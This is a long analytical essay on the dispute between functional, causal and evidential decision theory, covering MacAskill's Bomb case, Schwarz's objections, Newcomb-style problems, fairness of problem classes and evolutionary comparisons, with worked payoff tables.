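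One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora has to decide twice, without remembering the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She may choose at random, and the more likely she is to cooperate, the more likely Theodora is to cooperate on each occasion. This exact relationship would arise if, each time Theodora had to decide, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, did what most of them did with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Six of the seven Dorotheas would then be simulations, so Dorothea would be 6/7 sure that she is one.

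Three policies are ratifiable for her. Their expected payoffs, worked out from the numbers in the example, are:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy available, but 36% is the worst. Always defecting is ratifiable because a single simulation that cooperated couldn't change the majority if the others all defected. So a CDT agent with these beliefs may follow the best policy, but nothing in her theory tells her to choose it over the other two. FDT and updateless EDT agents compare the policies directly and choose the best. (Newcomb's problem doesn't have this complication, since any increase in the chance of taking one box improves the expected payoff.)

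The main results cover only agents who make no distinguishing observations, so they don't directly apply to the transparent boxes. They also require the behaviour of predictors and twins to change without sudden jumps as the agent's probabilities change, which excludes a predictor who fills the box only if the agent is at least 50% likely to take just one box. Cooper and colleagues show that for some problems with such jumps, no reasonable theory of where the agent might be will always make the best policy acceptable to CDT.

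## Whether to follow the best policy once the facts are known

An FDT agent who loses the toss in counterfactual mugging hands over $100 that she could have kept. Paying was the best policy before the toss, but it doesn't follow that paying is the right act once she knows how the coin fell. Critics of FDT have built cases in which sticking to the best policy leaves the agent much worse off than losing $100 would.

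### A visible bomb

The best-known example is Bomb, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict her choice. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and otherwise left that box empty. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. The agent is happy, she is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

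Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100 and live. MacAskill says that FDT recommends Left, but as Wei Dai pointed out in a comment, this depends on whether the simulated agent saw a bomb, which MacAskill's story leaves open. If it saw none, the forecast depended only on what the agent does when Left is empty, not on her response to a bomb, and FDT would also recommend Right. FDT recommends Left only if the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing the bomb. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* repairs the case along these lines, under the name "Bomb*", and also drops the simulation.

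With that repair and the same $100 fee, an FDT agent compares two policies. Let *D* be the dollar value of her loss if she burns to death, and *e* the predictor's error rate. If there is no bomb, she takes Left and pays nothing.

| Policy on seeing the bomb | Forecast right | Forecast wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb: $0 | Bomb: *D* | *e* × *D* |
| Take Right | Bomb, pays the fee: $100 | No bomb: $0 | (1 − *e*) × $100 |

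At an error rate of one in 10²⁴, Left is the better policy unless *D* is above about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death behaves as if *D* were $10 million, so under FDT she would pay the fee only if the error rate were above about 1 in 100,000.

A real person could hardly be so sure of the predictor. If she gave even a 1 in 10,000 chance to the bomb being in Left regardless of the prediction, a policy of taking Left would cost her $1,000 in expectation, and FDT would tell her to take Right. The objection is therefore about what FDT implies for an agent with the beliefs stipulated in the story. It doesn't show that FDT would often get people killed.

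### Choosing between two certain outcomes

MacAskill says that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what payoff each act would have should take the act with the highest payoff. He says that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. This is his reply to the possible objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything.

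Guaranteed Payoffs forbids much more than taking the bomb. Under this principle, Parfit's hitchhiker should not pay once she is safely in the city, and an agent who sees a million dollars in box B should take the other $1,000 as well. In a comment on the critique, the LessWrong user Vaniver gives a smaller version of counterfactual mugging, in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1 on a fair coin but collects only if the predictor forecasts that she would pay when she loses. An agent who would pay gains $0.50 a toss on average. But Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep the dollar once she has lost, so an agent known to follow the principle can never profit from the bet.

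This won't change the mind of anyone who already accepts CDT or EDT, since both theories tell the agent to keep the dollar. Another commenter thought applying the principle was little more than judging FDT by the standards of CDT. That is slightly unfair, because EDT satisfies the principle too. The principle rules out updateless choice in any theory. Updateless EDT and updateless CDT also tell the agent to take the bomb, and so does Meacham's cohesive theory, as Schmied notes. An updateful version of FDT would tell the agent to take the sight of the bomb as given and pay the fee.

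So Bomb isn't an objection to logical counterfactuals, and explaining FDT's success as precommitment doesn't avoid the problem it raises. Before the scan, a CDT agent with the same *D* would have bound herself to Left. Anyone who thinks that she should act as if she had done so must tell her to take Left, even though she will burn.

### Schwarz's cases

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar complaint using a case where the way out costs less. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and he published his objections in 2018. Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if exposed, and you can keep it secret by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who pays, though not infallible, and you will never be in such a position again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people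 who refuse seldom face blackmail. Schwarz finds this insane, because you are already facing blackmail and avoiding it isn't among your options. He admits that this is "not much of an objection", since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Schwarz's more useful point is that FDT evaluates possible outputs of a function, not what would happen if the agent performed each act. When an FDT agent considers refusing, she mainly pictures situations in which no threat arrives and she therefore refuses nothing. These situations can't be what would happen if she refused, because she would then be refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree, since they state the theory that way themselves, but they would still have to explain why the best output is also the right act.

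Schwarz's strangest case is Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", there is a good chance that he wouldn't exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and has a much better life.

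FDT gets this result by having the man give weight to the possibility of not existing, although he plainly exists, and treat his father's choice as varying with his own, although his father never predicted him. Precommitment would give him no reason to have children, because he didn't exist when a commitment could have influenced his father.

Schwarz also asks why an FDT agent doesn't suppose only that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. This would resolve the Procreation case, since the father's choice would be unchanged. But like imagining a different function, it would give her no reason to cooperate with a twin who shares none of her history.

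One commenter on the essay argued that the Procreation case is impossible. The father had the same reason to have children as the son only if the grandfather also followed FDT, and so on back to a first ancestor whose own father didn't follow it. That ancestor had nothing to gain from having children, so he had none and there were no descendants. The argument works only if he knew that he was the first. If he had the same evidence as his descendants, his decision function received the same inputs as theirs and returned the same output. Schwarz replied that he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case. They may do better in the sense that more of them get to exist, but that is an odd consideration for a man who already exists.

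### Three replies to Bomb

FDT's defenders mostly answer that we should judge the policy over every situation it covers. In his reply to MacAskill, Demski says that taking Left is the best choice given the probabilities that define the problem. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent disposed to take Left will do better than one disposed to take Right. Demski compares objecting to the policy because of the rare case where Left does worse to losing a bet with such favorable odds and then calling the bet irrational. Vaniver compares it to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed.

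Bomb is difficult because the agent in front of the bomb can still save herself for $100, whereas the gambler has already placed his bet and the passengers can't get off the plane. She is more like a passenger with a parachute who refuses to jump because being someone who wouldn't jump made her ticket cheaper.

MacAskill offers another criticism of judging choices by what the agent believed at the start. Suppose I expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but tasted both and preferred hummus. By my earlier beliefs avocado was the better choice, yet I should obviously take the hummus. Demski convincingly answers that a policy can assign a different act to each thing the agent might learn, so even by the earlier beliefs, the best policy is to take whichever sandwich turns out to taste better. Judging policies in advance usually leads to the same choice as updating, except when something,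 such as a predictor, responds to what the agent would do in a situation she may never reach.

Demski puts the disagreement in terms of game theory. We can draw Bomb as a tree that branches first on the forecast and then on the agent's choice. FDT picks the plan with the highest expected value for the whole tree. CDT also requires subgame optimality, which means the plan must be best from each point onwards, including points that the plan itself makes very unlikely. This makes the disagreement clear, but it doesn't settle whether a rational plan must meet the extra requirement.

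A second reply is that, as in Newcomb's problem, the agent may be the predictor's simulation, provided that the simulation sees a bomb too. Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, argued that she almost certainly is, and should take Left. But the probability depends on what she expects to do. If she is disposed to take Left, the real agent almost never sees a bomb while the simulation always does, so on seeing one she can be nearly certain that she is the simulation. If she is disposed to take Right, the real agent nearly always sees a bomb too, so her chance of being the simulation is only about one half. Taking Left would then give her an expected gain of $50 but an even chance of burning to death. Each disposition therefore gives her reason to act on it, and a CDT agent who reasons this way could end up with either.

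Here too, the reply works only if she cares about the real agent's money, and Dai notes that a purely selfish agent should act as if she were real. Some defenders also concede the case where nobody ran a simulation. Armstrong writes in a comment that an agent who knows this should take Right.

Another LessWrong user, dxu, tried to extend the reply to cases without simulations. dxu argued that when you receive the blackmail letter, you might be real or merely hypothetical, and your decision about paying determines which. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. It's hard to disagree, because an agent who wonders whether she is in a simulation is still running somewhere even if she is, while a merely hypothetical agent isn't running at all.

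The third reply is that Bomb stipulates an event that almost never happens. With an infallible predictor, an agent who takes Left on seeing a bomb could never see one, so the story would contradict itself. With a fallible predictor there is no contradiction, and the event doesn't have to be rare. One commenter suspected that tiny chances of horrible outcomes distort people's judgment, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Suppose we do this and let the predictor err 5% of the time:

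- Take Left on seeing the fine: 0.05 × $1,000 = $50 expected loss
- Take Right on seeing the fine: 0.95 × $100 = $95 expected loss

FDT still recommends Left, and one in twenty people who follow it will knowingly pay $1,000 to avoid paying $100. This version does seem less absurd, as the commenter said, but it violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly, and the loss is too common to dismiss as a freak event.

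So if the agent knows that she is real, only the first reply remains. Rarity matters only to someone who already judges the act by the whole range of cases. The first reply shows that Left is the better policy. Most causal theorists would grant this for an agent who can bind herself before the scan, but they deny that it makes taking the bomb right.

### The right act, the best procedure and the best character

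When someone calls a decision theory correct, they may mean that it gives the standard by which an act is right or wrong, that it is a good procedure to follow, or that it describes a good sort of person to be. MacAskill uses chess to explain the difference between a standard and a procedure. The standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play worse than one who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. An act utilitarian can similarly hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, while advising people to be honest and kind without calculating the effects on wellbeing.

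MacAskill thinks CDT and EDT are standards for acts. He reads most of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about success as claims about the best procedure to run over a lifetime, where an act is right if it comes from that procedure. If so, FDT is "not playing the same game" as its supposed rivals.

Even the standard for acts needs to be specified, because a physical agent will do whatever her program and the laws of nature lead her to do. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* proposes one way to compare acts, which is to imagine that a miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice and ask which act would then turn out better. By that test, she should take Right in Bomb, because the miracle happens after the forecast and so can't affect it. If we imagine instead that she had a different program all along, Left does better.

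MacAskill proposes "Global CDT", which assesses everything by its expected effects, including acts, rules, procedures and characters. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act may be to defect even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. This could happen if the players will meet repeatedly, or if other people can tell what sort of person someone is and treat her accordingly. Cooperating would still be irrational, but it would come from a disposition that is rational to have.

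Global CDT gives causal theorists a natural way to describe most of FDT's successes. By its standard, becoming someone who takes Left before the scan in Bomb is right, but the act of taking Left is still a mistake. Demski points out that FDT's output also seems right by this standard, since we can assess what an algorithm returns for a given input, and returning "Left" has good effects if a predictor runs the same algorithm. But as with son of CDT, the verdict depends on whether the scan has already happened, because becoming someone who takes Left after the scan can only do harm.

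Schwarz considers character from the point of view of an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. He would keep CDT and change what the agent wants. In his version of the twin dilemma, both prisoners serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A prisoner who cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own will look at the total:

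| | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Confess | 10 years | 10 years |

Silence is never worse and may be much better, so a CDT agent with these concerns stays silent. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. Schwarz acknowledges that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but says such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. This explains well why people who aren't updateless still keep faith and resist threats. It is less useful for deciding how a purely selfish agent should choose, which is the case the theories disagree about.

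### Whether a true theory must recommend itself

According to Derek Parfit, a theory can be true and still advise people not to follow it. In one of his examples, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but the man's ravings while it lasts are still irrational. A causal theorist can describe Newcomb's problem in the same way and say that, before the scan, CDT advises the agent to stop following CDT.

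Yudkowsky and Soares think that a correct theory should endorse its own use, and they report that, as far as they know, FDT does so in problems where the payoff depends only on what the agent does. They ask whether an FDT agent who has received a blackmail letter would want to switch to CDT for a moment and pay. She wouldn't, because she reasons that she would receive more blackmail if her decision procedure made such exceptions.

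The FDT agent uses FDT's own hypotheticals to evaluate her theory, so it is unsurprising that she endorses it. A rule against ever changing one's rule would also pass this test. A CDT agent in front of the bomb endorses her own theory too, because following it will keep her alive, and she would want to replace it only before the scan.

Demski makes a better argument than self-approval alone. He holds that the best procedures should follow the best policies, and that the best policies should take the best acts. CDT and EDT fail this requirement, because each would choose a different procedure for many future problems, while FDT may meet it. He thinks MacAskill's distinctions clarify the argument without defeating it. But Parfit's example is a direct objection to it. The robber cares only about how the drugged man will respond to threats, just as the predictor cares only about how the agent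 will choose, yet few people would call the man's responses rational because they are useful.

Unlike the drugged man, an FDT agent can give a reason for what she does, and she stands by her choice after reflection, which helps the case for FDT. A single theory for choosing both procedures and acts would also be neater, and an agent that designs its own successors might have practical reasons to want one. A causal theorist gives up that neatness without contradicting herself.

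MacAskill also questions the argument that everyone would want a beloved daughter to follow FDT. He says that if long-dead predictors had filled some boxes and he didn't know what was in them, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT, but if he knew and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT. His wish changes with his information even though her problem stays the same, so what we hope for a daughter may be a poor guide to how she should choose.

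### Whether the two sides disagree

The two sides may not disagree at all if they mean different things by "correct". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Schmied quotes, attributes much of academic philosophers' lack of interest in theories like FDT to a "semantic disagreement" about what the project of decision theory is and what words such as "right" mean. In online discussions of FDT in 2019, Ben Garfinkel distinguished the procedure that an agent does well to run from the criterion that makes an act rational, so an argument for the procedure needn't settle the criterion. Scott Garrabrant attributes the difference to how people think of themselves. He says most decision theorists take an agent to be a physical object, while readers of LessWrong tend to think "I am an algorithm".

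These diagnoses explain why the two sides often talk past each other, and they fit cases where an agent has time to prepare. In those cases, both sides can recommend the same preparation and disagree only about what to call the resulting act. When an agent has no time to prepare, they disagree about what it should do. In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Schmied describes an AI that someone creates and immediately blackmails, before it can commit to anything. It has to pay or refuse, and CDT and FDT recommend opposite choices however we define "rational".

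### What could justify the act itself

Schmied thinks this remaining disagreement is about metaphysics. FDT agents tend to do better, which is a reason to become one in advance, but it doesn't give the newly created AI a reason to refuse. Schmied sees three ways to supply such a reason.

The first is to believe in alternate realities. The agent sees a bomb, but her counterparts in other branches see an empty box, and her choice matches theirs. If there is a counterpart for every case in which the predictor is right, her death saves about a trillion trillion of them $100 each. The total is about $10²⁶, which is also how much she would have to value her life for FDT to have her pay the fee. So the belief gives her a reason to take the bomb if she cares about her counterparts' money as much as her own.

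On the second view, there is only one reality, and her decision settles what happened in the past. Refusing to pay makes it impossible, or at least unlikely, that the threat ever arrived. This view is more persuasive when the predictor is infallible. In Bomb the predictor can err, so an agent may take Left even though it predicted she wouldn't.

The third is a form of Platonism, the view that abstract objects such as numbers are real. The agent might be the abstract computation that both her brain and the predictor's model of her carry out. Schmied finds a hint of this in Yudkowsky and Soares's account of how their agent reasons in front of the transparent boxes, where she describes her present thoughts as a procedure "(maybe) implemented by my body". Schmied says that to get FDT's answer this way, she would have to treat it as an open question whether her own experience is happening at all.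 He points out that even Descartes, who doubted nearly everything else, did not doubt that.

FDT's defenders can object that every decision theory considers things that won't happen. A CDT agent in a deterministic world also pictures herself performing acts she won't perform. Schmied replies that she could make any of those pictures true by choosing the act, whereas an FDT agent pictures situations that her own observations have already ruled out. Nate Soares seems to accept that the dispute is partly metaphysical. In a passage Schmied quotes, he says that "you're flat-out metaphysically wrong" would be a valid objection to his position, while an appeal to guaranteed payoffs wouldn't be.

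Schmied's conclusion is probably too strong. An agent could believe in a single ordinary reality and still hold that an act is right if it belongs to the policy that was best in advance, much as many people think a promise still binds when keeping it no longer does any good. That is a claim about what agents ought to do, and it requires no unusual beliefs about what exists. Schmied considers a related view, on which the agent cares about alternate realities without believing in them, and rejects it because he thinks nobody really cares about what they take to be unreal. He may be right about most people's psychology, but that doesn't make the view incoherent. Its weakness is that a causal theorist can decline to share it, and then neither side has any further argument to offer.

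Some updateless choices also have better metaphysical support than others. In a comment on Schmied's essay, Dai says that ignoring an ordinary observation fits well with the belief that all possible worlds exist, because the worlds the agent hasn't observed are then as real as her own. It is much less clear what could support ignoring a mathematical fact, such as the digit of pi that can replace the coin in counterfactual mugging, because the agent has no counterpart in a world where the digit is different.

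## Comparing decision procedures by results

Since neither side can give the other a reason to change its view of what makes an act right, they might compare results instead. One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", because agents who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with $1,000,000 and agents who take both usually leave with $1,000.

### Who had the better options

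Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. *Poor one-boxers* gives the same reply with smaller sums, where one-boxers usually choose between $100 and $110, and two-boxers between $0 and $10. Taking both boxes is worth $10 more to everyone, and the one-boxers are richer only because they had better options.

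James Joyce defended this reply in 1999 with a version of the story that makes the reply easier to accept. A psychologist meets you on Monday and offers you a $1,000 bill. He says that last Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would take it. Refusing the bill plainly does not change your bank balance.

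Lewis would have liked to show that the one-boxers' wealth proves nothing on anybody's theory, because a predictor can always arrange to reward whatever is irrational. He concluded that he couldn't. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million only for people whom he expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard:

1. If taking one box is the irrational choice, one-boxers can expect the million and two-boxers can't. But then EDT recommends taking one box, so it isn't irrational.
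2. If taking both boxes is the irrational choice, two-boxers can expect the million, and EDT recommends taking both.
3. If EDT ranks the two choices equally, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so EDT doesn't rank them equally.

An EDT agent can be unlucky, but she can't expect in advance that the choice her theory rejects will pay better. Lewis called the dispute over Newcomb's problem a standoff, because two-boxers can consistently dismiss the difference in wealth and one-boxers can consistently take it seriously. *Richness and rationality* (2018) reaches the same verdict. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow proposes a link between the two that a causalist could accept, namely that rational choosers are distinguished by the wealth they create in the long run rather than the wealth they end up with.

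Differences in wealth sometimes do reflect differences in rationality, so a causalist still needs a way to tell when. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, proposes that they do when everyone had the same opportunities. He describes an observer who puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for anyone he judges to have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people take one box and green-eyed people take both, the one-boxers get rich, but they would have been $1,000 richer if they had taken both. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is just like this. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers get rich because they tend to have the kind of brain the predictor rewards.

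Wells then describes a problem in which EDT agents do worse although everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and she gets the same box either way. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay, and sets a light:

- If the box holds the check and he forecasts that she will take it for free, he turns the light on.
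- If it holds the invoice and he forecasts that she will pay, he turns the light off.
- In the other two cases, he tosses a second coin to decide.

She can look at the light before she chooses, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, people who look at the light get these average results:

| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
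| Take the box for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent who has seen the light pays for the box, because among people who see the same light, those who pay do better than those who don't. She can foresee this, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking. She then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

The people who pay do better in each column but worse overall because they see the light on only one time in four, while people who take the box for free see it on three times in four. So even here, whether "the people who did this ended up richer" is true depends on which people we count. Updateless EDT and FDT agents take the box for free, since the chance of a check is one half under any policy. As with XOR blackmail, the problem comes from combining conditioning with updating.

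Wells's case against EDT is stronger than his defence of two-boxing. Nobody thinks an agent's policy affects the coin, so both sides can agree that everyone had the same chance of a check. In Newcomb's problem, he counts the opportunities as unequal because the contents of the box don't causally depend on the choice. Supporters of FDT don't accept that standard. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent can get the million just by predictably taking one box, whereas nobody can change her eye colour by deciding to.

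### What to vary

The argument from wealth resembles an experiment, and Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats it as one. A pharmacologist varies the drug and measures the disease. A decision theorist varies something about the agent and measures how well she does, but has to choose what to vary and what to hold fixed. With the usual payoffs and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, three designs give these results:

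| Design | Opaque boxes | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the act and hold the prediction fixed | Both boxes, by $1,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
| Compare people who act differently on the same evidence, and let the prediction differ | One box, by $979,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
| Vary the theory and make a new prediction for each agent | One box, by $979,000 | One box, by $979,010 |

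The rows match the advice of CDT, EDT and FDT, in that order. MacDermott and colleagues describe a similar experiment for CDT, in which one would assign acts at random to agents like oneself and record how they fare. The assignment would have to come from outside the problem so that the predictor couldn't foresee it, which removes the link between act and prediction that one-boxers care about.

Greene prefers to vary the theory. False beliefs, bad luck and limited abilities can stop an agent from getting what she wants, and he finds it odd to count her rationality as another obstacle. He appeals to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied games in which two people win a prize if both say "heads" or both say "tails". Answering at random, as standard game theory suggests, wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling held that the best rule in such a game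 is rational, whatever its justification.

Greene's experiment is an ordinary causal one, in which he asks what happens to an agent because she has a certain theory. It favours one-boxing when the predictor examines an agent who already has the theory. But with twins who came to reason alike independently, it favours defecting if the experimenter changes only one twin's theory and cooperating if he changes both. He can't use the results to decide which change to make, because choosing between them means taking a side in the dispute about what depends on a twin's choice.

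In a passage quoted in *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives*, Caspar Oesterheld says that decision theorists have no agreed measure for comparing theories, even on a single problem, and that settling on a measure is probably as hard as settling on a theory.

### Rival notions of dominance

Dominance may look like a way around this difficulty, because it doesn't involve averages. One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. But someone has to say what the states are. The familiar table for Newcomb's problem has a column for a full box and a column for an empty one, and taking both boxes is better in each. The same four outcomes can go in a different table:

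| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates if the states are whether the predictor is right or wrong. Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning works only if the states are independent of the act, but as Greene notes, CDT requires causal independence and EDT requires evidential independence. Whether the box is full is causally independent of the act, so a causalist uses the familiar table. An evidentialist can use whether the predictor is right, because she is right 99% of the time about both kinds of people. FDT presumably requires the states to be independent of the output of the agent's decision function, which also rules out the familiar table.

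Even two-boxers disagree about causal dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use counterexamples to argue that the principle is false. They still defend taking both boxes, using a different principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with getting the most actual value.

Another kind of dominance applies to sequences of acts. An agent follows a dominated strategy in this sense if she could have been certain of doing better with some other strategy. Avoiding such strategies is the least controversial meaning of "winning", and the first of four that *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) examines.

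They accept that an agent should avoid sure losses, but find that this leaves her much freedom. The standard theorems show that she avoids sure losses if she behaves as though she had some set of probabilities and some utility function. They don't determine which probabilities she should have, or even require her to calculate with any. She could represent her uncertainty by a range of probabilities, rule out any plan that does worse than another across the entire range, and use a different principle to choose among the rest.

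The other three meanings do little better, according to *Winning isn't enough*:

- **Doing well in the long run.** Some methods of learning approach the best possible results if they can keep trying forever. An agent who cares about an irreversible event, such as a global catastrophe, doesn't get unlimited attempts and may never observe the outcomes that matter to her.
- **Having done well in the past.** A record of success is evidence about a new problem only if the same mechanisms are at work in both. Her belief that they are can't rest on past success alone, or the same question arises again.
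- **Giving the answers we expect.** Someone might reject EDT because it tells her to pay in XOR blackmail. But if she thinks acts matter only for their consequences, her feeling that an act is wrong isn't itself a measure of its consequences.

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that choosing between theories also requires principles that don't come from performance, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. One commenter objected that nobody thinks avoiding dominated strategies is enough to guide action. That may be so, but the essay is aimed mainly at people who say we can choose between CDT, EDT and logical decision theories by picking whichever gets the most utility. It succeeds against them, because "gets the most utility" means something different in each row of the table of designs.

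Another commenter argued that a seemingly dominated act can win by preventing the situation in which the agent would have to choose it. For example, an agent's disposition to refuse blackmail can deter the blackmailer. This is a reason to evaluate policies as well as acts, but only for someone who already accepts updateless choice.

### Fair problems

Anyone can make a decision theory look good by inventing a problem that rewards it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A predictor who pays only followers of this theory will make them rich, but nobody should adopt the theory for that reason. To exclude such cases, supporters of FDT compare theories only on fair problems, in which an agent's payoff depends on what she does or would do, not on which theory she uses to decide.

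LessWrong's *Fair problem class* gives the example of a game that pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y, which is fair. The game would be unfair if it paid the $10 only to agents who chose X because it comes earlier in the alphabet. Greene makes a similar distinction and counts Newcomb's problem as fair, because the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing regardless of the reasoning behind it. He therefore thinks causalists should stop saying that the predictor rewards irrationality and accept that rational agents sometimes end up poorer.

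A problem can be fair to one kind of agent and unfair to another. According to an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a problem is fair to an updateful theory if the payoff depends only on how the agent responds to what she actually observes. For an updateless theory, the payoff may depend on how she would respond to any observation. Counterfactual mugging is unfair by the updateful standard, because the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would have done after tails. So anyone comparing updateful and updateless theories on fair problems must first choose a standard of fairness.

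A simple game shows a further weakness in the definition. A player presses either a red or a green button. A machine works out which button an FDT agent with the player's beliefs and goals would press in her place, and pays her $1,000 if she presses the other one. Suppose the FDT agent would press red.

A CDT agent who knows this presses green and collects the money. An FDT agent can't win, because if her function returned "green", the machine's answer would be green too. Yet the game seems to satisfy the definition of fairness, since it pays anyone who presses green and nobody who presses red, whatever their reasons.

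The FDT agent can object that the game isn't the same for her as for other players. If the machine were replaced by a sign reading "green wins", she would press green and get paid like everyone else. A causalist will answer that the two games are the same, because the machine has finished its calculation and the green button now pays $1,000 to whoever presses it. By a causal standard, this game is fair and Newcomb's problem is unfair because it gives people unequal opportunities, while FDT's standard gives the opposite verdicts. Each side can use its own account of what depends on a choice to exclude the problems where its agents do badly.

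A better rule would forbid any problem that names a particular theory. The machine could compare each player with a copy of herself, and every deterministic player would then get nothing. The twin prisoner's dilemma satisfies this rule because each agent plays against her own twin. But the disagreement remains, because a CDT agent faces a twin who defects and an FDT agent faces one who cooperates. Wells would say the FDT agent had the better opportunity.

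Bargaining causes similar trouble without a machine. Suppose two players must divide $10, and one of them will concede $9 to a "rock" (a program that demands $9 whatever happens) but not to an agent who reasons. *LDT and everything else can be irrational* points out that an agent who follows a logical decision theory would wish that someone had hard-coded her to demand $9. Calling this opponent unfair protects the theory, but the agent still has to play against him. No theory can average more than $5 against itself here either, because the two players share at most $10.

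### Comparing theories over a class of problems

A theory that does best on one problem may just suit that problem, so it is useful to compare theories across many. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Daniel Hintze published such a comparison, "Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas", in April 2014. It compared CDT, EDT, timeless decision theory and a version of updateless decision theory that chooses whole policies, on problems including Parfit's hitchhiker and the "curious benefactor", which seems to be a form of counterfactual mugging.

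For Hintze, one procedure dominates another if it does well on every problem where the other does well, and on some where the other does badly. He argues that, in this sense, timeless decision theory dominates both CDT and EDT, and updateless decision theory dominates timeless decision theory. This test is more demanding than pointing to one favourable case, since alphabetical decision theory would fail it.

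The result depends on Hintze's choice to measure performance by expected utility before the agent enters the problem. An updateless theory picks the policy that scores highest on that measure. Someone who prefers to measure performance after the agent learns the facts has no reason to accept the ranking. In counterfactual mugging, for example, refusing to pay is better by that measure.

The result also depends on which problems are in the class. If a class includes the game with the two buttons, FDT no longer dominates a theory that wins it. When no theory dominates, someone has to decide how much each problem counts. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent could do better than both CDT and EDT by following CDT on some days and EDT on others. She would score higher on an average over problems, but she would need to know in advance which theory suited which problem.

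### Evolution

One way to avoid choosing the weights by hand is to let agents compete and see which kinds multiply. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, has FDT agents compete with followers of other theories, and reports that FDT performs well in classical game-theory problems too. He regards all these theories as attempts to maximise expected utility, so he would adopt whichever does it most effectively, regardless of which makes the most metaphysical sense.

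A small example shows that competition doesn't remove the need for a comparison class. Players meet in random pairs for one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Half the players follow FDT and half follow CDT, and all the FDT agents make the same choice.

| | FDT agents average | CDT agents average |
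|---|---|---|
| Players can tell which theory the other follows | 2 | 1 |
| Players can't tell | 1.5 | 3 |

If agents can tell which decision procedure the other uses, FDT agents cooperate only with each other and spread through the population. If they can't, FDT agents still cooperate at first, because they expect 1.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. But CDT agents take advantage of them and multiply faster. Once FDT agents fall to about a third of the population, they no longer expect more from cooperating, so they defect too.

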